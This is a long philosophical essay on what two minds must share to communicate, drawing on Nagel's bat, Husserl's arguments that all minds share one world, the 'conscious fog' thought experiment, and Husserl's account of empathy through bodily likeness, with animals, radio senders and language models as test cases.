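# What shared structures would communication with non-human minds require?

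## Kinds of understanding and kinds of shared structure

Communication with non-human minds is the exchange of signs between humans and thinking or experiencing beings of any other kind: animals, extraterrestrials if there are any, and artificial systems. (Calling an artificial system a non-human mind does not imply that it is conscious.) The main philosophical question is what two such beings must have in common to understand each other. Philosophers and scientists have proposed a common world, a similar body, a common logic, overlapping beliefs, common ways of acting, translatable concepts, and common problems. Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), who founded phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience, argued that any two minds could in principle come to understand each other, though others have doubted this.

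Part of the disagreement comes from the word "understand". One person may say she understands her dog and another that nobody understands dogs, and both may be right because they mean different kinds of understanding.

### Four levels of understanding

Two beings coordinate when each adjusts its actions to the other's and the joint result is better for it. Dogs and their owners do this routinely. The Independent reported an experiment in which researchers from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Germany fitted about 20 dogs with eye-tracking headgear while the owners tried to draw the dogs' attention to hidden food. The dogs looked at the owner's hand when the owner only gestured, but attended to the food when the owner also looked towards it. The sample is small, but that matters little here. A dog may take its owner to mean that there is food over there, or it may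 have learned that food tends to follow when a hand and a pair of eyes are directed at the same spot. It looks in the right place either way, so successful coordination doesn't show whether there is anything to translate.

Translating means saying in one's own language what another being's signs say. Suppose that a codebreaker recovers the order "Move the convoy to the northern harbour on Thursday". She can put it into English without a word missing and still have no idea why anybody gave it. There may be a storm coming, or a raid, or the whole order may be a trick meant for codebreakers. To follow the writer's reasons she would have to know the beliefs and aims that made the order a sensible one to give. (She also has an advantage that most of the cases below lack. There was a human language underneath the cipher, and she probably knew which one.)

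Understanding what another mind's experience is like goes beyond understanding its reasons. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, argued that an organism is conscious if and only if "there is something it is like to be that organism". He observed that grasping another's experience is a problem even between people. He could not grasp what experience is like for a person deaf and blind from birth, and presumably that person could not grasp what his is like. Yet the two could still discuss whether to sell a house and follow every step of each other's reasoning.

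The order of the levels is only rough. A person can be fairly sure that an injured dog is in pain, and have some notion of what that is like, even though the dog has said nothing to translate. A scholar can translate a letter from someone long dead, with whom no coordination is possible. So each level needs its own argument, and a structure that matters for one may be irrelevant to the next.

### Required, helpful or merely common

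A structure that two minds share may be required for communication, helpful to it, or irrelevant to it. Chess by post has examples of all three. The players must follow the same rules, or they are not playing chess. A common notation helps, though with patience they could convert one notation into another. Both players may also be left-handed, but this has no effect on the game.

Observation alone can't easily distinguish the structures that understanding requires from those that merely accompany it. Everyone who held a conversation before there were talking machines had lungs, but that doesn't show that conversation requires lungs. Almost all the minds that humans have understood well were human and shared nearly everything, so even a thousand successes among them do little to show which shared structures were necessary. One clear case of understanding without a given structure would refute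 the claim that understanding requires it. A failed attempt shows much less, because communication fails for many reasons.

A structure can be required for some kind of understanding without being enough to guarantee it. Humans share a planet and a type of body and still misunderstand each other, sometimes for centuries. In *Fifth Meditation*, the last part of his *Cartesian Meditations*, Husserl noted that people who belong to the same world can live in different surrounding worlds of culture. Each person first understands his own culture, and its members can come to understand its past in a way that outsiders cannot. A common world may still be required for understanding a foreign way of life, but by itself it provides little of that understanding.

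Understanding can also be one-way or mutual. An archaeologist who deciphers a tablet interprets its author, but the author never interprets the archaeologist. For mutual understanding, each party has to interpret the other and needs some way to notice and correct misreadings. This might require shared structures that one-way interpretation does not. Anyone who claims that communication requires a similar body, for example, therefore has to specify which level of understanding requires it, whether it is necessary or only useful, and whether the claim covers one-way or mutual interpretation.

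### Three test cases

An animal that perceives by echo, a distant being known only through radio signals, and a language model that writes fluent English differ from humans in very different ways, so they are useful test cases for the candidate shared structures.

Nagel chose the bat because it is a mammal, so few people doubt that it has experience, but its main sense resembles none of ours. Most bats emit rapid high-frequency shrieks, and their brains correlate these with the echoes to discriminate distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as precisely as humans do by sight. A bat plainly shares with humans a physical environment, a warm body and the need to eat. Nagel was also willing to ascribe to it some version of pain, fear, hunger and lust. But he thought humans could not conceive of the specific character of these experiences, above all of perceiving by sonar. In his view,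 imagining oneself with webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in one's mouth shows only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does. It is also uncertain whether a bat's calls to other bats mean anything that a human language could express, and whether a bat has reasons that anyone could follow, though Nagel did not discuss either question.

For the distant being, suppose astronomers pick up a radio signal with a pattern that no natural source would produce. The sender inhabits the same physical universe, and either it or something it built can generate and modulate radio waves, so somebody there understands some physics. Almost everything else is unknown, including what kind of body and senses the sender has, whether it is one being or many, and whether it is still alive. If the source is a hundred light years away, a question and its answer take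 two centuries, which rules out coordination in the dog owner's sense.

Nagel thought it likely that some conscious life elsewhere in the universe could not be described even in the most general terms that humans have for experience. But he also imagined a Martian scientist with no understanding of vision, who could come to understand lightning as a physical phenomenon but would never grasp the human concept of lightning or its place in human experience. If Nagel is right, humans can guess at a bat's hunger and fear but have no sentence from it to translate, whereas they might one day agree with the radio sender on the physics of an electrical discharge and still have no idea what, if anything, the sender feels.

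A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and hold a conversation. It shares its users' words more thoroughly than any animal does. It coordinates with them on tasks, translates, and gives reasons on request. But those reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. It is also unclear whether its words are about anything for the model itself or only for the people who read them. It has no living body and never learned what "cold" means by being cold. Nagel pointed out that an account of experience in terms of functional states could apply equally to robots or automata that behaved like people but experienced nothing. He added that such robots may be impossible, since anything complex enough to behave like a person might have experiences, but that nobody could discover this merely by analysing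 the concept of experience. By that argument, a model's fluent English does not show whether it has experiences.

### Intentionality and the search for what is essential

If observation has trouble separating what minds must share from what they happen to share, we need another method, and Husserl thought he had one. It starts from what philosophers call intentionality, the directedness of mental states at something. For example, we perceive a table, fear falling, or believe that it will rain. The term has nothing special to do with intending to do something.

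Zahavi's *Edmund Husserl* sets out the two components that Husserl found in every experience that is about something. The quality is the kind of experience it is, such as doubting, hoping or denying that it is raining. The matter is what the experience is about and how it presents that object. For example, one can think of Bilbao as the *de facto* capital of the Basque Country or as the city with Frank Gehry's Guggenheim Museum. Husserl allowed that some sensations, such as pain or dizziness, have no object.

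Husserl held that directedness belongs to the experience itself and does not come from an outside cause, so an illusion has it as much as a correct perception does. He also thought that perception has a meaning of its own before anyone puts it into words. A bat could then be aware of a moth as something to catch without having a word or definition for it, while a naturalist watching the same moth is aware of it as a specimen. Described this way, the bat and the naturalist differ in how they take the object, and one can at least ask whether the object is the same for both.

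Eidetic variation is Husserl's procedure for finding what belongs to every possible experience of a kind. One begins with an example, such as seeing a table, and alters it freely in imagination. One can change the table's colour, shape or surroundings, and finally replace it with a quite different object, as long as the result is still a case of perceiving something. Whatever survives all the changes is a candidate for an essential structure, a feature that no perception could lack. The table's brownness does not survive, but the fact that it shows only some of its sides at any moment seems to, however one moves the table or the viewer. The examples need not be real. In a passage of *Ideas I* (1913) that appears in *Edmund Husserl’s Phenomenology*, Husserl says that it makes no difference whether anything of the sort has ever occurred in actual experience. The imagined perceiver therefore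 need not be human, which is how the method aims to extend beyond the human case.

Husserl thought that the results would hold for consciousness as such, even though the person doing the imagining is always a human being with human habits. His reasons go back to a dispute about logic. His first book, *Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1891), looked for a psychological foundation for mathematics, and the logician Gottlob Frege accused him of psychologism, the view that the laws of logic are regularities in how people think. Husserl later attacked that view in the *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901). He argued that psychology is an empirical science whose findings are only probable, whereas the laws of logic are exact and certain. He also distinguished the process of thinking from its content. When two people think of Pythagoras's theorem, they go through separate mental processes but think of the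 same theorem. If the content were nothing more than the process, nobody could think the same thing twice, and, as Zahavi reports the argument, this would rule out ordinary communication as well as science.

The argument is strong, but it establishes only that people can share what they think without sharing the event of thinking it. It does not establish that experience has the same structure in every creature that has experience, and for that Husserl relied on eidetic variation. He was slow to distinguish phenomenology from psychology. The first edition of the *Logical Investigations* described phenomenology as "descriptive psychology", a label he soon regretted. *The Struggle to Distinguish Transcendental Phenomenology and Psychology* (Gutland and Wendt, 2023) argues that he never distinguished the two satisfactorily, and that many of his analyses are valuable psychology which readers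 mistake for a theory of knowledge.

Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought that Husserl's variation differs less from ordinary generalisation than Husserl supposed, since both start from particular facts. Alfred Schütz asked whether people can imagine beyond what they are used to finding typical. This problem is most serious for alien minds, because a human who fails to imagine a perception without some feature cannot tell from the inside whether the feature is essential to perceiving or their imagination is too limited. Nagel's bat example raises the same problem, because he held that our own experience supplies the basic material for imagination and so limits its range.

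The conflict with Nagel is smaller than it seems, because Husserl's method needs only structure. Nagel denied that humans can imagine the particular character of a bat's experience, but he was content to describe its sonar as a form of three-dimensional forward perception, which is a description of structure. It seems reasonable to treat the method's results as claims that would each be refuted by one well-described counterexample, imagined or real, and several of Husserl's present-day readers do so.

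Proposals for the structures that communication may require come from phenomenology, the philosophy of logic and language, the philosophy of mind, and computer science. The phenomenological proposal, from Husserl's *Fifth Meditation*, is that a common world essentially involves a "harmony" among the subjects who experience it.

| Candidate | What the two beings would share | Thinker most associated with it |
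|---|---|---|
| A common world | One world that both experience, each from its own side | Edmund Husserl |
| A similar body | Comparable senses, movement and bodily needs | Husserl, on recognising another being as a subject; Thomas Nagel, on conceiving its experience |
| A common logic | The same basic laws of thought | Gottlob Frege, who considered beings whose laws of thought contradict ours |
| Overlapping beliefs | A large stock of beliefs on which they agree | Donald Davidson, American philosopher, whose principle of charity tells an interpreter to take a speaker to be mostly right |
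| Common ways of acting | Activities and reactions within which words have a use | Ludwig Wittgenstein, Austrian-British philosopher, who spoke of a "form of life" |
| Translatable concepts | Concepts that each can express in its own language, with no alien content left over | Davidson again |
| Common problems | Tasks and constraints that any intelligent being meets, such as limited time and materials | Marvin Minsky, American computer scientist |

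## Husserl's argument that all minds share one world

Husserl thought that any two minds share a world, whether or not they ever learn of each other. In about a page in section 48 of *Ideas I*, he argues that nothing real could lie entirely outside our world. As part of this argument, he claims that humans could in principle reach an understanding with minds on the remotest stars.

### The argument of *Ideas I*

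In steps, the argument is this:

1. For anything real, some actual subject could in principle experience it.
2. Whatever one subject can know, every other subject can in principle know too.
3. So any two subjects could in principle come to understand each other, and their separate worlds of experience could join into one.
4. So nothing real lies outside the one world in space and time that our own experience belongs to.

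The first premise rests on a view of what it means to call something real. Husserl held that the word "thing" gets its meaning from the experiences in which things appear and prove to exist, so someone who supposes a thing that no experience could ever bear on is using the word without its meaning. One of his examples of an unknown thing is Neptune, which astronomers inferred from disturbances in another planet's orbit before anyone had identified it. Their hypothesis was about a real planet because they could work out from it where to point a telescope. Husserl calls the possibility of experiencing such a thing "motivated", meaning that what people have experienced so far gives some indication, however vague, of how they could come to experience it.

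The subject in the first premise has to be an actual one, because we can imagine a possible observer for anything. The German phrase is *irgendein* actual subject, meaning some subject or other. Kersten's English translation has "any actual Ego", which readers can easily take to mean every actual Ego, and that would make the second premise redundant.

In *Is Perception Essentially Perspectival?*, Wallner quotes a manuscript in which Husserl went further and called nature inconceivable without subjects who exist alongside it and can experience it. Many philosophers would reject the premise even in its milder form. They hold that whether a thing exists does not depend on whether any mind could find it, and Husserl offers them little in section 48 beyond his view of what "thing" means.

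Husserl did not prove the second premise. He said in the same passage that he had not yet got far enough to justify it in detail, and that later analyses would do so. He also moves quickly from the premises to mutual understanding. Two astronomers can know the same facts about a star and never hear of each other, so Husserl needs the other mind to be among the things that any subject could come to know. He could reply that a mind on a distant star is itself real, so the two premises cover it. The relation he has in mind is empathy (*Einfühlung*), his word for experiencing another being as a subject, not for feeling sorry for it. He doesn't say how deep the resulting understanding would go.

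### Hidden sides and other viewers

Husserl's account of perception supports the second premise better. Someone who looks at an armchair from the front can't see its back. This is an example of perspectival givenness, which means that a spatial object appears one side at a time, from a particular position. Husserl's own word for such a partial appearance is usually translated "adumbration". Yet the viewer sees an armchair, not just a front. The side that has passed out of view lingers in the experience, which Husserl calls retention. The viewer also expects further sides without knowing exactly what they will look like, which he calls protention.

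Zahavi (1997) argues in *Horizontal Intentionality and Transcendental Intersubjectivity* that seeing a chair, even alone in an empty house, involves a reference to other possible viewers. His argument concerns how the back of the chair is present to someone looking at the front. It can't be present merely as a side she saw earlier or will see later, because it exists now, together with the front. Zahavi also rejects the idea that it is present as the side she would see now if she were standing behind the chair. She can't stand in both places at once, so that perception is a fiction, and the chair would then consist partly of fictitious slices. The remaining answer is that the back is present as a side other people could see now. Husserl wrote in his manuscripts that one subject cannot have two aspects of a thing at the same time, whereas several subjects can, and must if they are all experiencing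 the same thing at once.

Zahavi may dismiss the imaginary viewpoint too quickly. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and in the same way the back of the chair may really be there although the viewer only hypothetically sees it from behind. But if Zahavi is right, a thing is by its nature open to more than one subject. That gives Husserl much of what he needs, but not all of it, because the possible viewers here are beings who could stand behind the chair and see its back. The second premise covers every subject, including any that might not perceive in that way.

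### Logical and material possibility

Husserl granted that a world outside ours is logically possible, by which he meant only that the supposition contains no formal contradiction. Material possibility is a stricter condition. "This patch is coloured and has no extent" contains no formal contradiction either, but anyone who understands what colour is can see that there could be no such patch. Husserl thought that a reality beyond all possible experience is impossible in the same way. He called it *Widersinn*, or countersense, and added in a footnote that he meant this as a term of logic, not an insult, since even the greatest scientists had occasionally fallen into it.

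Husserl accepted that humans may be unable to reach minds on distant stars, and that there are things no human experience will ever determine, but he attributed this to the factual limits of human experience. By his argument, understanding would still be possible in principle with a radio sender that died out before its signal arrived, which gives astronomers little encouragement. The claim is also very hard to test, because any number of failed attempts at contact would be compatible with it.

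In section 49, Husserl says that a world need not exist at all. Experience might fill up with conflicts that nobody could ever reconcile, until things no longer held together from one moment to the next and there were at most rough, passing unities that resembled things. Consciousness would be different, but it would go on. A mind whose experience had always been like that would be a subject with no world to share. Husserl doesn't apply this to the minds on the stars, but it seems to limit what he can say about them. If such a mind is possible, "every other subject" in the second premise ought to read "every other subject that experiences a world".

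### Two communities that never meet

In section 60 of the later *Cartesian Meditations*, Husserl returned to the question, this time for whole communities of minds. He calls each mind a "monad", a word he took from Leibniz and uses to mean a subject together with everything it experiences. He asks whether there could be two groups of monads with no connection between them, each with its own world, so that there were two infinite spaces and two times.

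Husserl calls the idea of two groups of minds with wholly separate worlds "a pure absurdity". He allows that the groups may have no actual dealings with each other and that their worlds may look quite different. But these would be only surrounding worlds, the parts and aspects of a single objective world that each community experiences and acts in. He compares the groups with beings who may live in stellar worlds that we cannot see. He thinks it is an accident that we and they haven't discovered each other, and that nothing in the nature of either side rules out doing so.

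Husserl argues that the two groups are not absolutely isolated because each, "as imagined by me", is in necessary communion with me or with some possible variant of me. Whoever raises the question has already connected the two communities by thinking of them both.

Taken at face value, this is a bad argument. A novelist can write about two villages that have never heard of each other or of her, and writing about both doesn't connect them. George Berkeley argued similarly in the eighteenth century that nobody can conceive of a tree that no mind conceives. The usual reply to him, that the act of imagining something is not part of what one imagines, also works here.

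Husserl has a stronger argument that relies on the word "co-exist". In *Cartesian Meditations* he says that for monads to exist together is for them to exist together in time. If two communities exist at the same time, one time contains them both, and they are no longer wholly separate. But anyone who believes in disconnected universes will say that both exist and that neither is earlier than, later than or simultaneous with the other. Husserl would have to reply that "both exist" means nothing unless some subject could in principle find both to be real, and that this subject's experience would join the two. That reply is reasonable if the first premise of section 48 is true, but it gives no independent reason to believe the premise, so the later argument depends on the earlier one.

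Husserl draws on Leibniz to explain why many worlds are conceivable although only one can exist. Leibniz said that God could have created any one of infinitely many worlds, but only one. Things are compossible when they can exist together, and two things may each be possible without being compossible. Husserl applies this to the self. A surgeon, for example, can imagine that she had gone to sea at sixteen or had never left her village. Each is a possible version of her, but they are not compossible with each other or with the person she actually is. Each version would also have had other people to deal with. In Husserl's view, each possible self comes with a whole world of other subjects, and two such worlds exclude each other just as two versions of the surgeon do. He adds that one does not invent the others who belong to one's actual self, but "can only find them".

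Husserl states the same view more bluntly in a manuscript from the 1920s, published after his death and quoted by Wallner. He grants that we can conceive of many equally possible worlds with separate groups of subjects, but denies that these worlds could coexist: "There can be only one world, only one time, only one space".

The comparison with the surgeon is weaker than it looks. Her imagined lives exclude each other because each would be hers at the same age. A community in a disconnected universe isn't a version of her or of anyone she knows, so it is unclear why its existence should exclude hers. Husserl can answer this only because he thinks every world gets its sense from the subject who starts from himself and works outwards. A reader who doesn't share his idealism has no reason to accept that.

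Little about communication depends on disconnected universes, because no signal could pass between them. Any being whose signals could reach us is in the same space and time as we are. But it may still not share a world with us in the sense Husserl needs, which is a world containing things that both sides can perceive as the same things.

### A conscious fog

Husserl held that any being, whatever its sense organs, could perceive a spatial thing only from a perspective. In *Ideas I* he said this even of God, who figures there as the idea of a perfect knower. In section 52, he also considers subjects who see better and further than we do, and says that they too would have to perceive things through appearances. The claim applies only to spatial things, and not, for example, to our own sadness, which we don't perceive from one side.

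Wallner points out that one could read this as a claim about things or about perceiving them. For Husserl the two readings are equivalent, because he never considers an object apart from the experiences in which it could appear.

The hard case for Husserl is a being that Martin (2005) imagines in *Husserl and the Logic of Consciousness*, a conscious intelligence whose body is a kind of fog. Where a human sees an object from one place, the fog "simply fogs all around it, taking in all sides at once". Wallner adds that every particle of the fog carries a sensor, and that the fog can soak through a solid object as well as surround it. If the sensors would leave gaps, we can suppose there are infinitely many of them. Even a bat is more like us than the fog is, since it perceives a moth by sonar from one place at a time.

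The argument against Husserl then takes four steps:

1. We can imagine perception that is not perspectival.
2. If we can imagine it, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, then perspectival givenness is not essential to the perception of spatial things.
4. So Husserl's claim is false.

The fog may be less outlandish than it sounds, since a hand closed round a marble touches nearly all of its surface at once, though this reveals nothing about the marble's colour or inside. The third step looks safe, because a feature missing from even one possible perception of a table cannot be essential to perceiving tables, so a defender of Husserl has to attack the first or second step.

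Michael Madary disputes the first in *Visual Phenomenology* (2017). According to Wallner, Madary says that an object partly immersed in the fog would appear differently to it than one wholly immersed, and that the appearance would change again as the fog turned or drifted, so the fog would still have a perspective. An anonymous reviewer of Wallner's paper similarly proposed that a view from everywhere is still not a view from nowhere.

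Both replies accept that the fog may perceive every side at once, and Wallner thinks this concedes the main point. "Perspective" can mean that a thing appears differently as one moves in relation to it, or that part of the thing is always out of view, so its sides must appear one after another. Husserl's claim includes the second, stronger meaning, which is why retention and protention matter to it. A fog that already perceived every side would need neither. Madary himself allowed that someone might rework the example to avoid his objection.

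The weaker meaning still matters a good deal for communication. A fog whose view changes as it drifts has a position and can change it. It could come over to the table, keep away from the fire, and notice a person standing in the doorway. A human and a fog could coordinate on these things even if nothing was ever hidden from the fog.

Harald Wiltsche (2013) discusses a being similar to the fog, with a hundred eyeballs arranged in a sphere around an object. He relies on a distinction between two ways of imagining. Someone standing on a cliff can imagine swimming in the sea below by imagining the cold, the taste of salt and the pull of the current, or by picturing herself from outside, as a small figure in the water, the way she would picture anybody else. Wiltsche thinks we can imagine the many-eyed being only in the second way. We have no idea how to imagine its experience from within, a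 limit he calls strong unimaginability.

Wiltsche concedes more than Madary does. He accepts that imagining the being from outside is enough to show that it is possible. He defends only the claim that Husserl's law is "apodictically evident". That phrase normally implies certainty, but he argues that in Husserl even this kind of evidence can turn out to be mistaken. Wallner agrees with him that we cannot imagine the experience from within. But if non-perspectival perception is possible, the law is false, however evident it seems to beings like us.

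Wallner attacks the second step instead. He says that when we imagine the fog, we picture mist wrapped round an object and add the thought that the mist perceives all of it. The picture would be the same if the mist perceived nothing. We only stipulate that it perceives, and could just as well stipulate something else. People who think they can imagine transparent iron make the same mistake, since they imagine something transparent and stipulate that it is iron. Wallner says such imagining lacks "relevant depth", which he connects with Husserl's distinction between merely having a thing in mind and having it before one. A man at his office may correctly judge that he switched off the hotplate at home, but he is in a better position to judge once he has gone back and looked. Husserl held that imagination can put a possibility before us in a comparable way, but Wallner argues that it doesn't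 do so for the fog.

This is the best of the replies, and it shows that the fog example does not refute Husserl's claim. Wallner regards it as a full defence of the claim, but it seems to be less than that, because the fog might be possible even though we haven't imagined it deeply enough to show that it is. Wallner also admits that it is hard to tell when we have imagined something deeply enough, and that there may be no general rule.

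The demand for depth is also a problem for Husserl, because his essential possibilities are supposed to come from imagination too. When we imagine reaching an understanding with minds on a distant star, we may picture an exchange of signals and then add the thought that both sides have understood. If adding the label "perceives all sides" doesn't show that the fog's perception is possible, it is hard to see why adding "they understand each other" should show that this understanding is possible. Husserl could answer that we know from our own lives what coming to understand someone is like, whereas nobody has ever had a view from everywhere. That answer helps as long as the distant minds are fairly like ours, but whether they must be is the point in dispute.

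### Whether the fog belongs to our world

Wallner also reconstructs how Husserl himself would have responded to the fog. Husserl would grant that the fog is logically possible. But he held that subjects constitute the objective world together. He meant that a thing counts as objectively there, and has the sense it has, through what many subjects do or could experience of it, not that they manufacture it. To constitute a world together, subjects must be capable in principle of empathy with one another. On this view, the fog could not take part in this. Whatever it does when it wraps itself round a table, it isn't perceiving our table, so it is no counterexample to a claim about how subjects perceive tables.

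Perhaps we could empathize with the fog in the ordinary sense. Wallner imagines a fog that comes up to us, complains about work, sighs, and regrets having spent too little time with someone who has since died. Husserl thought that everyday empathy starts from a likeness between the other's body and one's own. But a fog might be able to take human form and copy human movement and speech, and Wallner says that, for all he knows, his neighbour could be one.

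So the claim has to be that the fog is excluded in a deeper sense, as a partner in constituting the world. Wallner objects that Husserl would then be arguing in a circle. The fog would be no counterexample because it is not a possible subject in our world, and it would not be a possible subject because we cannot empathize with it. But in the deeper sense of "empathize", this only repeats that the fog isn't a possible subject. The only independent reason for excluding it is that it doesn't perceive perspectivally, and that is a reason only for someone who already believes that perception must be perspectival, which is the claim the fog was meant to test.

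The manuscripts that Zahavi quotes suggest another way to exclude the fog, but it has the same defect. If one subject can never have two aspects of a thing at once, then the fog must be a crowd of small perceivers, each with its own view, rather than a single mind. A critic who brings up the fog, however, is asking why one subject couldn't have all the aspects at once, and a rule that it can't doesn't explain why.

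### Necessary for us

Wallner accepts the story about empathy as an account of what Husserl believed, even though it fails as an argument. For Husserl, a world is possible in the relevant sense only if it is compossible with the actual world and with the community of subjects who share it. The fog fails this test because it is not compossible with subjects built as we are. Wallner concludes that Husserl's claims of necessity, such as the claim that perception must be perspectival, depend on our having the basic structure of experience that we do. He credits László Tengelyi with a similar reading, on which Husserl's necessities are conditional and his philosophy starts from certain basic facts that it does not try to derive.

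Husserl's argument still allows that things could have been otherwise. By "the actual world" he means the horizon of everything that any subject could perceive, think about or refer to, and within that horizon events could have gone many ways. The surgeon, for example, might have become a sailor. The condition does rule out a world for subjects with a fundamentally different kind of experience.

Husserl would certainly have denied that his argument is relativist, since he attacked the idea that truth varies from one species to another. Wallner notes that Husserl included animals in the community of subjects, and that limiting it to one biological species would have exposed him to a serious charge of relativism. Husserl's defence would be that he leaves nobody out, because the subjects he excludes are impossible. But that defence works only if our own structure of experience is more than an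 accident. If Husserl calls it necessary in his usual sense, he is saying that we must have this structure given that we have it, which is trivial. Wallner leaves the problem open, but suggests that the justification may lie in the decision to study the relation between subject and world, since anyone who does so has to take that relation as given.

The conditional reading need not lead to relativism. Consider the claim that any being whose experience has the same basic structure as ours perceives tables one side at a time. If that is true, it is true for the fog as well as for us, even though it doesn't describe the fog's experience. A relativist would have to say that the claim is true for humans and false for fogs, and nothing in Wallner's reading requires this. But the conditional reading does make Husserl's results less general. He wanted them to hold for consciousness as such, and this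 reading establishes them only for consciousness structured like ours and leaves open whether there are other kinds.

His claim that any two minds could understand each other narrows in the same way. If he excludes the fog, the claim has no exceptions, but only because a mind too different from ours to share our world no longer counts as a possible subject. "Any two minds could understand each other" then comes close to "any two minds that could share a world could share a world". The claim still has some content, since it covers bats and may cover the sender of the radio signal, provided their experience has the right structure. But it gives an astronomer no reason to believe that the sender's experience has that structure.

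Husserl could also accept that the fog shares our world. Suppose that it perceives our table from every side and all the way through, and that it can talk. Since it perceives the side facing us, it could learn which side we see from where we sit and tell us what is on the far side. We and the fog could correct each other's mistakes about the table. Such a fog would refute his view that perception must be perspectival, but not his view about mutual understanding. Only a fog that perceived our table but could never, even in principle, come to an understanding with us would refute both, and Martin's example gives no reason to expect that.

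None of these stories has much depth by Wallner's standard, so they can't settle which kind of fog is possible. But they suggest that Husserl linked two claims that don't have to be true together. Two beings may be able to talk about the same things even if they perceive them differently, provided each can work out what the other is in a position to notice. They might still not know what the other's experience is like. The fog could fully understand why a human buyer walks round a used car before paying for it, yet have no notion of what it is like not to see the other side.

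## Whether understanding another mind needs a similar body

Before we can work out what another mind is saying, we have to recognise it as a mind. Husserl thought that we do this through its body, which has to resemble our own. He wanted his theory of empathy to explain events like one that Heinämaa (2013) describes in *The Animal and the Infant*. Someone clearing leaves from a swimming pool notices that one of the brown specks on the water is quivering, and from then on she sees an insect there instead of a leaf. If Husserl was right, a mind with a very unfamiliar body would be hard to recognise, and a mind with no body might be impossible to recognise.

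### How a body becomes somebody

Husserl begins with our own bodies, which we can see and touch like other things but also feel and move from within. In this second respect he calls the body the lived body (*Leib*). Touch matters more here than sight. When a man scratches his nose, he feels something warm and smooth with his fingers, and he also feels the scratching in his nose. Husserl thought that a being with only sight would have no lived body, because although it might see its limbs and move them freely, they would only be things it saw.

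*Cartesian Meditations* describes the experience of another subject as developing in five steps, which depend on each other but need not happen one after another.

1. A woman perceives a body across the room that looks or moves like hers.
2. The two bodies form a pair in her experience. Husserl calls this pairing. It takes no decision on her part, much as two similar patches on a wall stand out together.
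3. Through the pairing, the sense "lived body" passes from her body to the other one, so she takes the other body to feel and perceive.
4. She takes it to perceive from its own position. She expects the other's view of the room to be like the view she would have if she went over there.
5. The other body's further behaviour confirms all this or cancels it.

Heinämaa explains the fifth step with a story about Husserl, who once prepared to greet a woman on the stairs of a waxworks. From a distance the figure had the shape and posture of a person, so he expected it to move like one. As he came closer it stayed still, and he saw that it was a wax dummy. Husserl called something whose behaviour is incoherent in this way a "pseudo-organism".

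People can confirm another person's experiences only through behaviour. A viewer who doubts that an armchair has a back can walk round and look, but she can't observe another person's headache directly. Husserl thought this was unavoidable, because if she had the other person's experiences as directly as her own, they would be hers, and the two would be the same person. He compares this to memory, because people can't return to the past to check a recollection, but they know their past through recollections that support each other. Similarly, nobody can directly observe someone else's anger, but a raised voice, a slammed door and a later apology support each other as signs of it.

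Understanding starts with simple bodily actions. The woman understands the other's hands as pushing or groping and the eyes as looking. She can then understand anger or cheerfulness, because she knows how she herself behaves in similar circumstances. Each success makes further understanding easier, and since pairing works in both directions, she may also learn something about herself.

Many philosophers have treated our knowledge of other minds as an inference from analogy: my groans go with pain, and that body groans as mine does, so it is probably in pain too. Husserl denies that pairing is an inference, or an act of thinking of any kind. He compares it to the way a child who has once understood what scissors are for then sees scissors as scissors at a glance, without recalling the first pair or comparing anything with it. Likewise, the woman at the pool doesn't reason from the quiver to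 the insect. Heinämaa likens the change to a gestalt switch, such as when a drawing of a duck turns into a drawing of a rabbit.

This convincingly describes what it is like to meet people, but it doesn't rule out an inference too quick to notice. It also doesn't show that the resulting belief is justified, since the wax figure produced the same experience for a while. The dispute matters for non-human minds because an inference can start from any sort of evidence, including a radio signal or a page of text, whereas pairing needs a perceived likeness. If Husserl is right, evidence could persuade us that a being has a mind without our ever experiencing it as having one.

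### How much likeness pairing needs

The bodily likeness can be slight. Even animals that imitate plants, such as the leaf fish and the praying mantis, can be recognized as animals by their eyes or fins. Heinämaa also describes sorting through a bucket of worms in which everything moves, but the dead worms move differently from the living ones. In a manuscript from the early 1920s, Husserl required only something like a sensitive skin and reactive movements. A perceiver can leave out whole layers of her own experience, such as everything visual, and transfer only the rest to the other. This is how a sighted person can experience a blind person, or an animal without eyes, as a subject.

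Heinämaa thinks some overlap between bodies must remain. A lived body with "completely different" capacities for sensing and moving is, in her view, a conceptual construction that nobody could meet in experience. This requirement is not very strict, because anything that finds its way around an obstacle already shares some of these capacities with us. It is also hard to apply to a being that nobody has seen, since astronomers who received radio pulses from a distant star would learn almost nothing about how the sender moves.

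A passage from Husserl, quoted in Kern's (2019) *Important aspects of Edmund Husserl's phenomenology and phenomenological philosophy*, suggests what two beings would have to share. In 1914 or 1915, Husserl considered someone looking at a picture of a Greek cemetery. The viewer isn't in the cemetery, but the scene appears from somewhere, and his eyes wander through it. Husserl says that the viewer's body could be quite different without disturbing the picture, but he can't remove the point from which the scene appears or some way of moving in relation to it. By this test, it matters very little whether two beings share bodily features such as arms and warm blood.

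A being that falls below the minimum may still have experiences. Marosan, in *Husserl and the Problem of Animal*, quotes Husserl's remark in the third book of *Ideas* that plants might have sensitivities after all, which humans could not recognise because there is no "bridge of empathy". Husserl never settled where consciousness begins. In some manuscripts he limits it to animals with a nervous system, and in others he considers plants and even single cells. Marosan adopts the narrower view for consciousness in the strict sense, because he thinks mainstream science would have to change a great deal before anyone could reasonably extend it further. Whether or not plants have experiences, Husserl's remark distinguishes having experiences from having a body that lets humans notice them.

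### Animals as fellow subjects

The second book of *Ideas* describes what all embodied subjects share. Each subject has a physical body that is also a lived body, in which it has sensations and which it can move at will. This body is its point of orientation, from which it finds things near or far, left or right. The subject's experiences follow one another in a single stream of time. This description applies to dogs as well as humans.

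Husserl held that no species, including ours, has an optimal experience, one that would reveal everything about things, so other species can add to what we know. In his example, a hunting dog smells game that its master can't detect, and the hunter learns from the dog what is in the wood. Heinämaa adds that sharks and microbats, with their more powerful senses, extend our perceptual grasp of nature. This suggests that communication doesn't need the same senses on both sides. If the dog's nose were no better than the hunter's, the dog would have much less to contribute. But the two need to be in the same wood, and each has to be able to see or smell where the other is heading.

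Husserl calls animals abnormal "variants" of humanity and treats the human being as the normal case. Heinämaa explains that he has two ideas of normality. An experience can be normal because it agrees with other experiences, or because it makes our experience richer and more complete. Blindness is another norm in the first sense but a restriction in the second. She also points out that, for a blind person, the sighted are abnormal. The human case seems to be the norm only because humans are doing the describing, and another species would presumably start with itself. That makes the claim less arrogant, but people still risk finding in animals only what they first found in themselves.

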